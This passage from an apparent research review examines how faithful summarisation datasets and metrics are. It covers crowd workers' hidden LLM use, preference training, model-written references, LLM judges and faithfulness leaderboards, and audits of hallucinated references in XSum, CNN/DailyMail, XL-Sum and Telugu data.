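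The medical abstracts were about as long as XSum's articles, so at $1 each, new references for XSum's training set would cost about $204,000 instead of $1.2 million. But a language model might then write a third or more of them.

A larger study followed within weeks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a site that specialises in research studies, and estimated that workers used language models for about 30% of the summaries. They then assigned 720 workers at random to nine conditions, which combined different ways of asking workers to do without a model with different obstacles to using one. The table gives the estimated share of model-written summaries:

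| Request to the worker | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| To use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest combinations almost halved the use of language models but did not end it. Asking workers afterwards was also unreliable. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used a model, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

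The direct request not to use a language model also lowered a rough measure of quality, the number of keywords with essential information that each summary kept from the abstract. Among summaries classified as human, this measure fell by 6.2%. Summaries classified as written by language models kept more of the keywords than the human ones did (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike, which is a serious drawback in a dataset meant to show how differently people summarise.

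Both studies date from mid-2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected their estimates to go out of date quickly. They noted that new tools could already read text from images and work without copying and pasting. Language models are now far more widely used, so the share of workers using them on open crowd-work sites is probably higher, and showing text as images or blocking copying and pasting is probably less effective. DUC, SAMSum, QMSum and SQuALITY all predate ChatGPT, which makes their summaries more valuable as examples of unaided human writing.

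Researchers who hire writers today have some defences that the crowd-work studies did not test. They can interview applicants, keep the same people for months and get to know how they write. They can also pay by the hour, as Wang and colleagues did with their students, so that a writer earns nothing extra by finishing early. SQuALITY's payments to freelancers would be riskier now, because a fixed fee per story rewards speed and the bonuses favour complete answers, which a language model can produce in seconds. Having people write under supervision is probably safest for short texts, but it would be expensive for stories that take half an hour to read.

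## Using model-written references or none

If hired writers are likely to use a language model anyway, a dataset maker could run the model directly and save the fee. A better reason to use a model is that readers may prefer its summaries to the references, as raters have for several scraped datasets. Such references hold models back, because a model trained to reproduce them learns their faults along with their strengths, and ROUGE gives a lower score to any summary that differs from the reference, even a better one. Checking faithfulness requires only the summary and its source document, not a reference, so a person or program can do it in any field, including those where nobody writes summaries.

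Model-written references are also faster to produce. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* that a freelance writer typically needs about 15 minutes to write one news summary, while a large model can write hundreds in a few hours.

In response to this argument, some researchers train models on people's choices between summaries, some have a strong model write the references or the training data, and some score summaries without references.

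### Training on people's preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with Reddit posts and their TL;DRs. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and trained models to reproduce these summaries in the usual way. They then improved the models as follows:

1. Labellers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. These came from various models or were the post's own TL;DR. The published data contain 64,832 such comparisons.
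2. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a post and a summary and returns a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the summariser so that its summaries earned higher numbers.

For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂, training the reward model r means minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ converts the difference into a probability. If both summaries get the same number, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the preferred one. If y₁ leads by 2, its chance is 88%.

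The summariser does not simply maximise r. Its full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the summariser gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability from the original model trained on TL;DRs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the summariser from drifting towards texts unlike any that the reward model has seen. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened it, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher rewards went with summaries that labellers liked less.

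With a suitable penalty, the method produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries labellers preferred to the TL;DRs 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to reproduce TL;DRs, the figure was 43%. The models trained with the new method wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their success. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

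Labellers may prefer a summary that is not faithful. They also rated accuracy, meaning how well the post supports what the summary says, and the preference-trained models did best on this too, but their biggest gain was in coverage of the important points. In one example, a man asking for advice on his first date writes that he is "really nervous and excited" and later "a bit scared". His own TL;DR overstates this as "terrified", while the preference-trained model's summary understates it as "a bit nervous and excited".

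The reward model was good at detecting gross errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The reward model was worse at recognising improvements that shortened a summary. When labellers improved a summary and made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

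The experiment shows that preferences are a better target than scraped TL;DRs, but it does not compare preferences with carefully written references. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. At 15 minutes per summary, writers could have produced 4,000 new summaries in every thousand of those hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect a matching set of high-quality summaries. Their method still depends on references, because the summariser learned from TL;DRs first and the penalty keeps it close to that starting point.

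### References and training data written by models

Xu and colleagues wanted to compare 19 small language models on 2,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom and recent BBC coverage. They considered the datasets' own references too poor for this, so they had two larger models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B, write new ones.

To check this choice, they used existing collections of summaries that people had rated. They ranked the systems by similarity to a reference and by human ratings, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The averages cover three collections, one of which consists of XSum articles:

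| Score and reference | Relevance, average | Relevance, XSum | Coherence, average | Coherence, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, original | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L, Qwen | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L, Llama | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, original | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore, Llama | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

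Model-written references are clearly better than the original ones for judging relevance, especially on XSum, where the original references contain a lot of information that isn't in the article. For judging coherence, they make little difference on average, and on XSum the BBC's own sentences work better.

The table has no column for faithfulness, and Xu and colleagues used a separate detector for that. This was sensible, because model-written references can contain hallucinations too. Models also don't always follow instructions. The prompt specified two sentences, but one of the references that Xu and colleagues print, about a Manchester derby, has four.

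Model-written summaries can also serve as training data. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small open models summarise texts from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, and had GPT-4o mark every unfaithful phrase. This produced 111,897 training summaries, 43% of which contained at least one marked phrase. The rate depended heavily on the model:

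| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 17% | 25% | 30% |

Even the better model's summaries therefore need checking before anyone trains on them. Still, 25% on XSum is far below the 77% that Maynez and colleagues found in the dataset's references. The gap is probably real, although GPT-4o may have missed errors that a human annotator would mark.

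Huang, Yan and colleagues did not want to throw the unfaithful summaries away. Goyal and Durrett's masking makes a model ignore unsupported words, whereas these methods train it to avoid them. For an unfaithful word to which the model gives probability p, they compared two additions to the quantity that training minimises:

gradient ascent: ε log p

unlikelihood training: −ε log(1 − p)

Here ε sets how much the unfaithful summaries count. Both terms decrease as p falls, but as p approaches zero, the first decreases without limit while the second levels off at zero. With the first term, training can therefore keep lowering the probability of a word that the model would hardly ever choose, possibly at the expense of everything else it has learned. This difference may explain why unlikelihood training was the least sensitive to ε. A third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the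 model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

All three methods improved faithfulness scores over training on the faithful summaries alone, and unlikelihood training did best. In one SAMSum chat, Pam needs someone to collect balloons and Robert asks her to text him the shop's address. The ordinary model wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the model with unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he asked for it.

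However, the evidence comes from three automatic scores. One of them, G-Eval, used GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training data, and the same circularity weakened the results for SummFC. The other two, AlignScore and BARTScore, do not depend on GPT-4o.

### Scoring against the source document

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes question-based methods, as well as entailment models, for comparing a summary with its document. One model writes questions about the summary, another answers them from the summary and again from the document, and the score is the share of matching answers. A bad question or a wrong answer distorts the score, and the method works best for facts that the document states outright. Malin and colleagues find that a large language model asked to judge the text directly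 usually agrees best with human judgements.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with human faithfulness labels. On the part based on CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-4o scored 62.3 out of 100, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. GPT-4o's low score is another reason to be cautious about the labels in the previous experiment.

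A small model can be a good judge. FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 tasks, at much lower cost. Si and colleagues trained it on explanations that a larger model wrote for existing labels. They dropped every example on which the larger model disagreed with the label, which removes some bad labels but also some of the hardest cases. They tried to compensate by choosing varied examples.

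### Two leaderboards

Two public leaderboards now rank language models by how well they keep to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2 of one of them, Google's FACTS Grounding. The other comes from Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector called HHEM and introduced a new, harder version of its leaderboard in November 2025.

| | FACTS Grounding v2 | Vectara |
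|---|---|---|
| Documents | Up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, medicine and law | About 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from ten subject areas |
| Task | Answer questions, summarise or rewrite, using only the document | Summarise in at most 20% of the original length |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | HHEM |
| Score | Share of responses judged acceptable, averaged over the judges | Share of summaries judged hallucinated |
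| Unhelpful answers | Count as failures | Refusals are left out |
| Best score at launch | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% |

On FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) came next, with scores too close to rank. These scores are from December 2025, so they do not include the leading models of late 2026. Vectara updates its list from time to time. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a page about the project, lists May 2026 as the last update and HHEM-2.3 as the detector.

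A newer or generally stronger model is not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall result on Google's four factuality tests, but trailed the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. On Vectara's test, it hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, about four times the rate of the much smaller Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also had rates above 10%.

The percentages on the two leaderboards are not comparable. FACTS rejects a whole response for one unsupported claim, and its requests often require long answers. Vectara's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", which is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, since a faithful summary may state what the document implies. Vectara's detector may or may not apply the same standard.

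Both organisations also have a commercial interest in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises caution about the exact rankings because Google runs a test in which its own models compete. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle holds the private test questions and runs the tests, which prevents developers from training on them. But Google owns Kaggle, so the test is still not independent. Vectara also keeps its articles private, and outsiders can only run an open version of its detector, which may give different results.

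### Faithful summaries that say little

A system can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying only a document's first sentence. That might be a decent summary of some news articles, since Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles to the reference highlights. But the first sentence of a government report or a short story would be useless as a summary.

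Vectara does little to stop a developer from getting a low hallucination rate by training a model to write as little as possible. It reports the average length of each model's summaries and the share of articles the model agreed to summarise, and its chart of the best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. But a one-sentence summary counts as an answer, and the prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum.

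In FACTS, judges first decide whether a response is grounded in the document, then whether it adequately answers the request, and a response must pass both checks. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report. The response calls wind energy renewable and clean but adds that "it has some challenges too". The report supports all of this, but the response fails because it leaves out nearly everything the user asked for.

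A yes-or-no check catches empty answers more easily than incomplete ones, so a summary with half the key points might pass. In another part of the suite, which asks questions about images, Cheng and colleagues use a finer check. People list the facts that a good answer must contain, and a judge looks for each one. The same method would measure a summary's coverage properly, but somebody would have to read each document and decide what matters in it, which is much of the work of writing a reference.

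### The judges' mistakes

Language models tend to rate their own output too highly. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce this bias, and Xu and colleagues used two models to write references for a similar reason. Two judges do not remove the bias, because if each favours its own family, Gemini and GPT models both gain an advantage over Claude and Grok, which have no judge on the panel. Gemini and GPT models took the top four places on FACTS Grounding, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last, with 36.2% and 29.3%, so favouritism cannot explain most of the ranking.

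Ordinary errors are a bigger concern. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. From the published rates, one can work out that people found 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses detected | Grounded responses wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |

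GPT-5 agreed with the human raters on 72% of the responses, and Gemini agreed with them on 76%. A judge that labelled every response grounded would have agreed with them on 79% but missed every ungrounded response. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for grounded responses and the F1 for ungrounded ones. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100, and none of the other models and prompts they tried did better.

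If the judges erred at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would be close to the maximum. This estimate is rough, because the judges' error rates surely vary from model to model, but it suggests that a score of 74% does not mean a quarter of the responses are unfaithful.

### Mistakes in the human labels

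Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the human raters' mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels of two news benchmarks, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235). They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary for unsupported content. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, including all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval.

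When both models disagreed with the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). Across the two benchmarks, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both found an error in a summary that people had labelled faithful, but in only 27 of the 40 where both accepted a summary that people had labelled unfaithful.

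People therefore seem to overlook errors more often than they invent them. But the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a confidently worded explanation beside a highlighted phrase may have swayed them. They also reviewed only disputed cases, so any error that the models and the original annotators all missed is still in the data. A blind review that included some undisputed summaries would be more convincing.

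The models were less reliable when only one of them disagreed with the label, especially when it was GPT-5 Mini rather than the stricter Gemini. The reviewers sided with GPT-5 Mini in 4 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed, and with Gemini in 26 of 35.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that annotators accept a summary if most of it is right, and the overlooked errors are consistent with this. By the usual definition, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one scores 0, a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues had their five models judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then tested whether the human label for the whole summary followed the minimum or the mean more closely.

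On two of the benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean of the judgements than with the minimum for all five models. On HaluEval, for example, the most accurate model's correlation was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean did better for three of the five models. Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but hardly changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes this would take, and found that all five models made fewer when checked against 492 sentences labelled by hand.

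An annotator also checked some of the sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, both on DiverSumm, the benchmark with scientific papers and government reports, and on the other three:

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
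| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, but the difference between benchmarks is large enough to matter. The HaluEval figure may be weaker evidence about annotators than the other figures, because HaluEval includes CNN/DailyMail references and some of the confirmed errors are leftover web-page text.

These mistakes affect the choice of judge, since researchers usually prefer the one that agrees best with human labels. If annotators label a summary faithful despite one unfaithful sentence, a lenient judge will look more accurate than a strict one. Labelling each sentence separately would help, though Zhang and colleagues found the same leniency when a sentence contains several claims.

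Another remedy is to give the judge human annotations. FaithJudge shows a language model the errors people have marked in other summaries of the same article, then asks it to judge a new one. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method needs no reference summary, but it only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

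## How many scraped references are unfaithful, and whether it matters

The case against scraped references depends on how many are unfaithful, and published estimates vary. For XSum alone, they range from about a third to more than three-quarters, mostly because researchers counted different things as faults and combined their annotators' votes differently. Researchers who accept the higher figures still disagree about how much the faults matter, because many of the unsupported details are probably true.

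### Leftover page text

The easiest faults to count are scraps of the web page that the extraction program picked up along with the summary. For *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) inspected references from CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom and noticed that the same kinds of scrap kept coming back, such as links to other stories, placeholder text and web-page code. They then used simple search patterns to estimate how many references were affected:

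| Dataset | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

One CNN/DailyMail reference, about the footballer Michael Carrick, ends with a link to a story about his team's Christmas party. A Newsroom reference is only an advertisement for the Washington Post's news pages. In CNN/DailyMail, such references are about nine times as common in the test set as in the training set, so they probably do more harm to scores than to training.

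Search patterns find only faults with a recognisable form. A reference that contains a city that isn't in the article looks like any other sentence, so somebody has to read the article to notice the problem.

### Reading references against their articles

Tejaswin and colleagues read 200 pairs from each of three datasets. Two of them independently gave every pair one of six labels, and the whole team then discussed the pairs on which the two disagreed. Three of the labels are for faults, and a pair gets the first one that applies:

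1. Incomplete or irrelevant: the reference breaks off, or has nothing to do with the source document.
2. Entity missing: the reference contains a name, date or event that is not in the source document.
3. Evidence missing: the names are all there, but the reference relies on something else that the source document lacks.

The other labels describe how much a sound reference rewrites its source, from near-copying to drawing conclusions that take some reasoning. By this count, 55% of XSum's references were faulty, compared with 44.5% of Gigaword's and 18% of CNN/DailyMail's.

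Almost 14% of the Gigaword pairs were incomplete or irrelevant, which leaves about 31% with missing names or facts. That fits well with earlier figures. Matsumaru and colleagues found that about 30% of first sentences did not entail their headlines, and Kang and Hashimoto found that 35% of headlines needed new facts.

Maynez and colleagues examined only XSum, but in more detail. They trained annotators in two pilot rounds, then had three read each of 500 test articles with its reference, highlight every stretch of the reference that the article did not support, and label it intrinsic or extrinsic. A reference counted as hallucinated only if all three had given the same label to at least one of its words. 73.1% of the references contained an extrinsic hallucination and 7.4% an intrinsic one. Some contained both, so 76.9% contained at least one. The annotators agreed well for a judgement of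 this kind, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 on individual words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Hasan and colleagues ran a third audit to check XL-Sum, and included XSum and CNN/DailyMail for comparison. Two annotators read each pair of article and summary, with around 250 pairs per dataset or language. They judged whether the summary conveyed what the article was about and, if it did, whether it contained anything inconsistent with the article and whether it contained anything a reader could not infer from it. They were told not to use outside knowledge, and a summary counted as having either of these faults if at least one annotator said it did. The share of summaries with something a reader could not infer was 72% for XSum, 37% for English XL-Sum and 25% for CNN/DailyMail. In XL-Sum's other languages, it ranged from 25% for Arabic to 43% for Spanish.

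XL-Sum did much better than XSum, which is surprising because both take their references from the top of BBC articles. Guo and colleagues found no significant improvement with any of their three automatic detectors. The annotators' result deserves more weight because they read for meaning, but it comes from a single small sample. The rate of unfaithful references also varies within XL-Sum. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) used spot checks and found that summaries of articles under 100 words very often contained something the article lacked.

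### Why the figures for XSum differ

Including the name filter that Nan and colleagues used to clean training data, there are four estimates for XSum:

| Source | What counts as a fault | Who judged | How they combined votes | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | A name that the article lacks | A program | No votes | 34% | 0.1% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | A missing name or fact, or a broken reference | Two of the researchers | Discussion | 55% | 18% |
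| Hasan and colleagues | Anything a reader cannot infer | Two hired annotators | One "yes" was enough | 72% | 25% |
| Maynez and colleagues | Any unsupported or distorted word | Three trained annotators | All three had to mark the same word | 77% | Not tested |

Sampling error explains little of the range. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 55% (200 references) and 4 points for the 77% (500 references).

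The estimate depends most on what counts as a fault. The name filter ignores dates and numbers and cannot detect a wrong statement about the right people, so the 34% is best seen as a minimum. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) makes a similar point about models' summaries, which can be unfaithful even if all the names are correct.

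The gap between 55% and 77% is harder to explain, but borderline cases probably account for some of it. In one XSum pair, the article about a weather warning lists counties, which the reference sums up as "most of Wales". *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) calls this a hallucination, because the summary needs outside knowledge. Someone who knows Welsh geography would call it a fair inference. Tejaswin and colleagues might have given this pair their label for sound references that take some reasoning, while an annotator who had to highlight every unsupported word might well have marked the phrase.

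Voting rules can also change the result a lot. Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if every annotator marked it. Under this rule, about 1,530 of their 2,000 model-written summaries contained a hallucination, but the paper later reports that 1,869 had at least one marked hallucination. The larger number presumably includes every summary that any annotator marked. If so, counting single votes would raise the rate from 77% to 93%, and the rate for references would probably rise too.

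Hasan and colleagues did count single votes and still got a slightly lower figure than Maynez and colleagues. Their annotators answered one question about the whole summary, which makes small additions easier to miss than checking it word by word. They also skipped this question for the 8% of XSum summaries that didn't convey what the article was about.

Two other figures are easy to mistake for estimates of how many scraped references are unfaithful. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) cites studies that found unfaithful content in around 30% of summaries, but models wrote those summaries. SummFC leaves out 42% of XSum's pairs, but that share depends on the cut-off Guo and colleagues chose.

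The higher figures better estimate how many XSum references contain anything unsupported, because two teams with different annotators and rules arrived at 72% and 77%. Tejaswin and colleagues' 55% may be closer to the share with a gap that an informed reader would notice. XSum is much worse than CNN/DailyMail in every audit that covers both.

### The Telugu audit

The most alarming figures are for Telugu, a language of southern India. In *TeSum*, Urlana, Surange and colleagues (2022) applied the filters designed for their own dataset to the Telugu parts of XL-Sum and MassiveSumm, another scraped news collection. Only 2.6% of the XL-Sum pairs and 3.4% of the MassiveSumm pairs passed. Dahan and Stanovsky cite this as evidence that 97% of the samples are low-quality.

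Most of the failures in XL-Sum come from one rule about length. Urlana and colleagues wanted summaries that cover nearly all the relevant information in an article, so they rejected any shorter than a fifth of the article's length. The rule removed 11,920 of the 13,025 pairs. It would also remove a typical pair from the standard English datasets, since XSum's references average 21 words for 376-word articles and CNN/DailyMail's average 54 words for 682-word articles. Only 2.4% of XL-Sum's Hindi pairs passed the filters, yet Hasan and colleagues' annotators thought that 91% of the Hindi summaries they read conveyed what the article was about.

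Urlana and colleagues also had raters score 200 Telugu pairs from each dataset from 0 to 4, without knowing which dataset a pair came from. The table shows how many pairs scored at least 3:

| Quality | XL-Sum | MassiveSumm | TeSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 43 | 185 |
| Readability | 176 | 144 | 188 |
| Creativity (new wording) | 12 | 51 | 170 |
| All three | 4 | 35 | 154 |

To score 3 for relevance, a summary had to cover at least 60% of the relevant information, which one or two sentences can rarely do. Raters lowered a summary's relevance and creativity scores if it included content from outside the article. Unfaithfulness may therefore explain some of the low scores, but there is no separate score for it.

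Some of the Telugu pairs are certainly broken. In XL-Sum, 17 articles have the same reference, which is Telugu for "Read these too". In another pair, the source document is a few lines introducing a video about a war victim, while the reference reports the destruction of the Syrian city of Raqqa, which isn't mentioned in those lines. But more than a quarter of MassiveSumm's Telugu references just repeat the opening of the article, which makes them poor summaries but faithful ones. The audit is good evidence that scraping works badly for Telugu, but not that 97% of the references are unfaithful.

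### How serious the additions are

References rarely contradict their articles. Hasan and colleagues' annotators found contradictions in 1.2% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and none in XSum or English XL-Sum. Maynez and colleagues found intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of XSum references, but their definition includes details such as "President Obama", which the article does not contradict. Automatic checks are a poor guide to contradictions, since Maynez and colleagues' entailment model classified 20% of the same references as contradicting their articles.

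In XL-Sum, more than three-quarters of the summaries with unsupported content had small additions such as first names. If XSum's additions were equally small, the 77% would be much less worrying.

But Maynez and colleagues' data suggest that the additions are larger. Their annotators highlighted stretches of the references that averaged seven words. The published totals imply that each annotator marked about nine words per reference as extrinsic hallucinations, or two-fifths of a typical XSum reference. The annotators may have highlighted a whole phrase when only one word in it was unsupported. Even so, stretches this long are hard to explain if most of the additions were first names.

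The additions can include the most striking part of the story. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes an XSum article about an attack "on the Linn Road in the town". The reference adds that the town was Larne and that the attackers had baseball bats and a hatchet. A reader who knows Northern Ireland might infer the town from the road, but not the weapons.

### Whether a true addition is a fault

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary. They point out that people naturally draw on what they know when they summarise, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Guo and colleagues disagree. They say the one certain requirement of a summary is that its content comes from the source document, and they consider a reference that adds to it a bad example even if the addition is accurate.

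The first view depends on the additions being true, which Maynez and colleagues tested only for the models' summaries. Three annotators looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google, and agreed almost perfectly. Maynez and colleagues left out the references because these were "presumably factual". That is a reasonable assumption about BBC journalists, but it means nobody checked the roughly 385 references with hallucinations. Checking them would have increased the work by only about a fifth.

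Some details also stop being true. In another of *PrefixNLI*'s examples, the unsupported detail in the reference is that a man called Pidgeley currently plays for Forest Green, an English football club. This may have been true when it was published, but a model that learns it could repeat it long after he has left.

Guo and colleagues' view also has a drawback, because applied strictly it can count a correct statement as an error. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of model-written summaries that uses the same definition, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless would then count as a hallucination.

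It also seems unfair to blame the journalist, because the introduction only becomes unfaithful when the dataset maker separates it from the article and pairs the two as summary and source.

This distinction helps to settle the disagreement. A journalist who adds a cyclist's correct first name doesn't mislead readers, and most would prefer "Katie Archibald" to "Archibald". But a model that receives only the remaining text has to get "Katie" from what it learned in training, or guess. Training may be enough for an Olympic champion, and Hasan and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may explain why pretrained models do so well on these datasets. General knowledge would not reveal what weapons a group of attackers in Larne had, even if the reference describes them correctly.

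#### Separating true additions from false ones

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) take a position between the two. They accept true additions as useful background and want to remove only the false ones. In one of their examples, a summary by BART correctly expands the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". In another, BART places a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe", but it happened at the Lindt Cafe. Neither article contains the added detail, so comparing the summary with the article cannot show which addition is true.

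Cao and colleagues therefore look at how probable each detail is. For a name, place, date or number e, the rest of the summary c and the source document S, they calculate

prior probability = P(e | c)

posterior probability = P(e | c, S)

One language model estimates how probable a detail is when given only the rest of the summary, and a second does so when also given the article. The article should make a false detail only slightly more probable, if at all. A classifier takes the two probabilities and whether the detail appears in the article, and compares them with the same information for examples that people have labelled. It distinguished true details from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for treating everything absent from the article as false.

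The weakness of this method is that it measures how predictable a detail is rather than whether it is true. "Jean-Claude" is easy to predict before "Juncker", but the first name of an unknown crime victim is hard to predict even if the reporter got it right. The human labels may have a similar bias, because the annotators marked a detail as non-factual when they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. When Cao and colleagues apply the classifier to training references, it will probably reject some true but obscure facts. That may not be a bad thing, because a model could only have guessed them.

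### Choosing a standard for each use

Guo and colleagues' standard is better for choosing training references when a model has to work from the document alone. It matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where a user may act on a detail without checking it. It also takes less work to apply, because checking whether an addition is true requires searching for evidence that sometimes doesn't exist.

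Tests of faithfulness detectors need the same standard, because the right answer has to follow from the texts the detector receives. Maynez and colleagues tolerated true additions, but their annotations are now used to test detectors. *Thomson* (2026), which concerns the continued training of large models, includes a test based on these annotations, and its only criterion is whether the article directly supports the summary.

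Maynez and colleagues' standard suits summaries that people will read as news, provided somebody checks the additions. It also suits systems that can search for background information, although what they find should then count as part of the source. A dataset maker could apply the same idea to XSum by giving the model the facts it lacks. Leaving the introduction in the article would also supply them, but a model could then copy the reference word for word.

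True additions do less harm when a reference is used to judge whether a model has picked the right main point. The reference about the attack in Larne still shows what the journalist considered most important, even if no model could have inferred the hatchet from the article. Anyone using references this way should compare the main points rather than count matching words, and check faithfulness separately against the article.

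## What models learn from unfaithful references, and what scoring rewards

Unfaithful references can do harm in training, by teaching a model to write similar sentences, and in scoring, by giving higher marks to summaries that resemble them. Either effect can occur without the other, because researchers can score a model against XSum's references without training it on them, or train a model on XSum and have people judge its summaries without using the references.

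### Learning to fill gaps

During training, a model can learn to predict the next word of a reference from the article only if the article states or implies that word. Otherwise, it can only learn what usually appears in that position. For example, BBC introductions tend to give people's full names, so a model trained on XSum learns to put a first name before a surname, and learns which first names are common. When a new article contains only a surname, the model adds a likely first name.

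In summarising the article about the London mayoral election, one of the models that Maynez and colleagues trained on XSum referred to Zac Goldsmith as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", presumably because UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage. Another correctly supplied the missing year, 2016, but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and gave his party as Labour.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 articles by four such models, in the same way as they checked the references:

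| Summaries | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 5.4% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 4.6% |
| Transformer, pretrained on general text | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| XSum references | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | Not checked |

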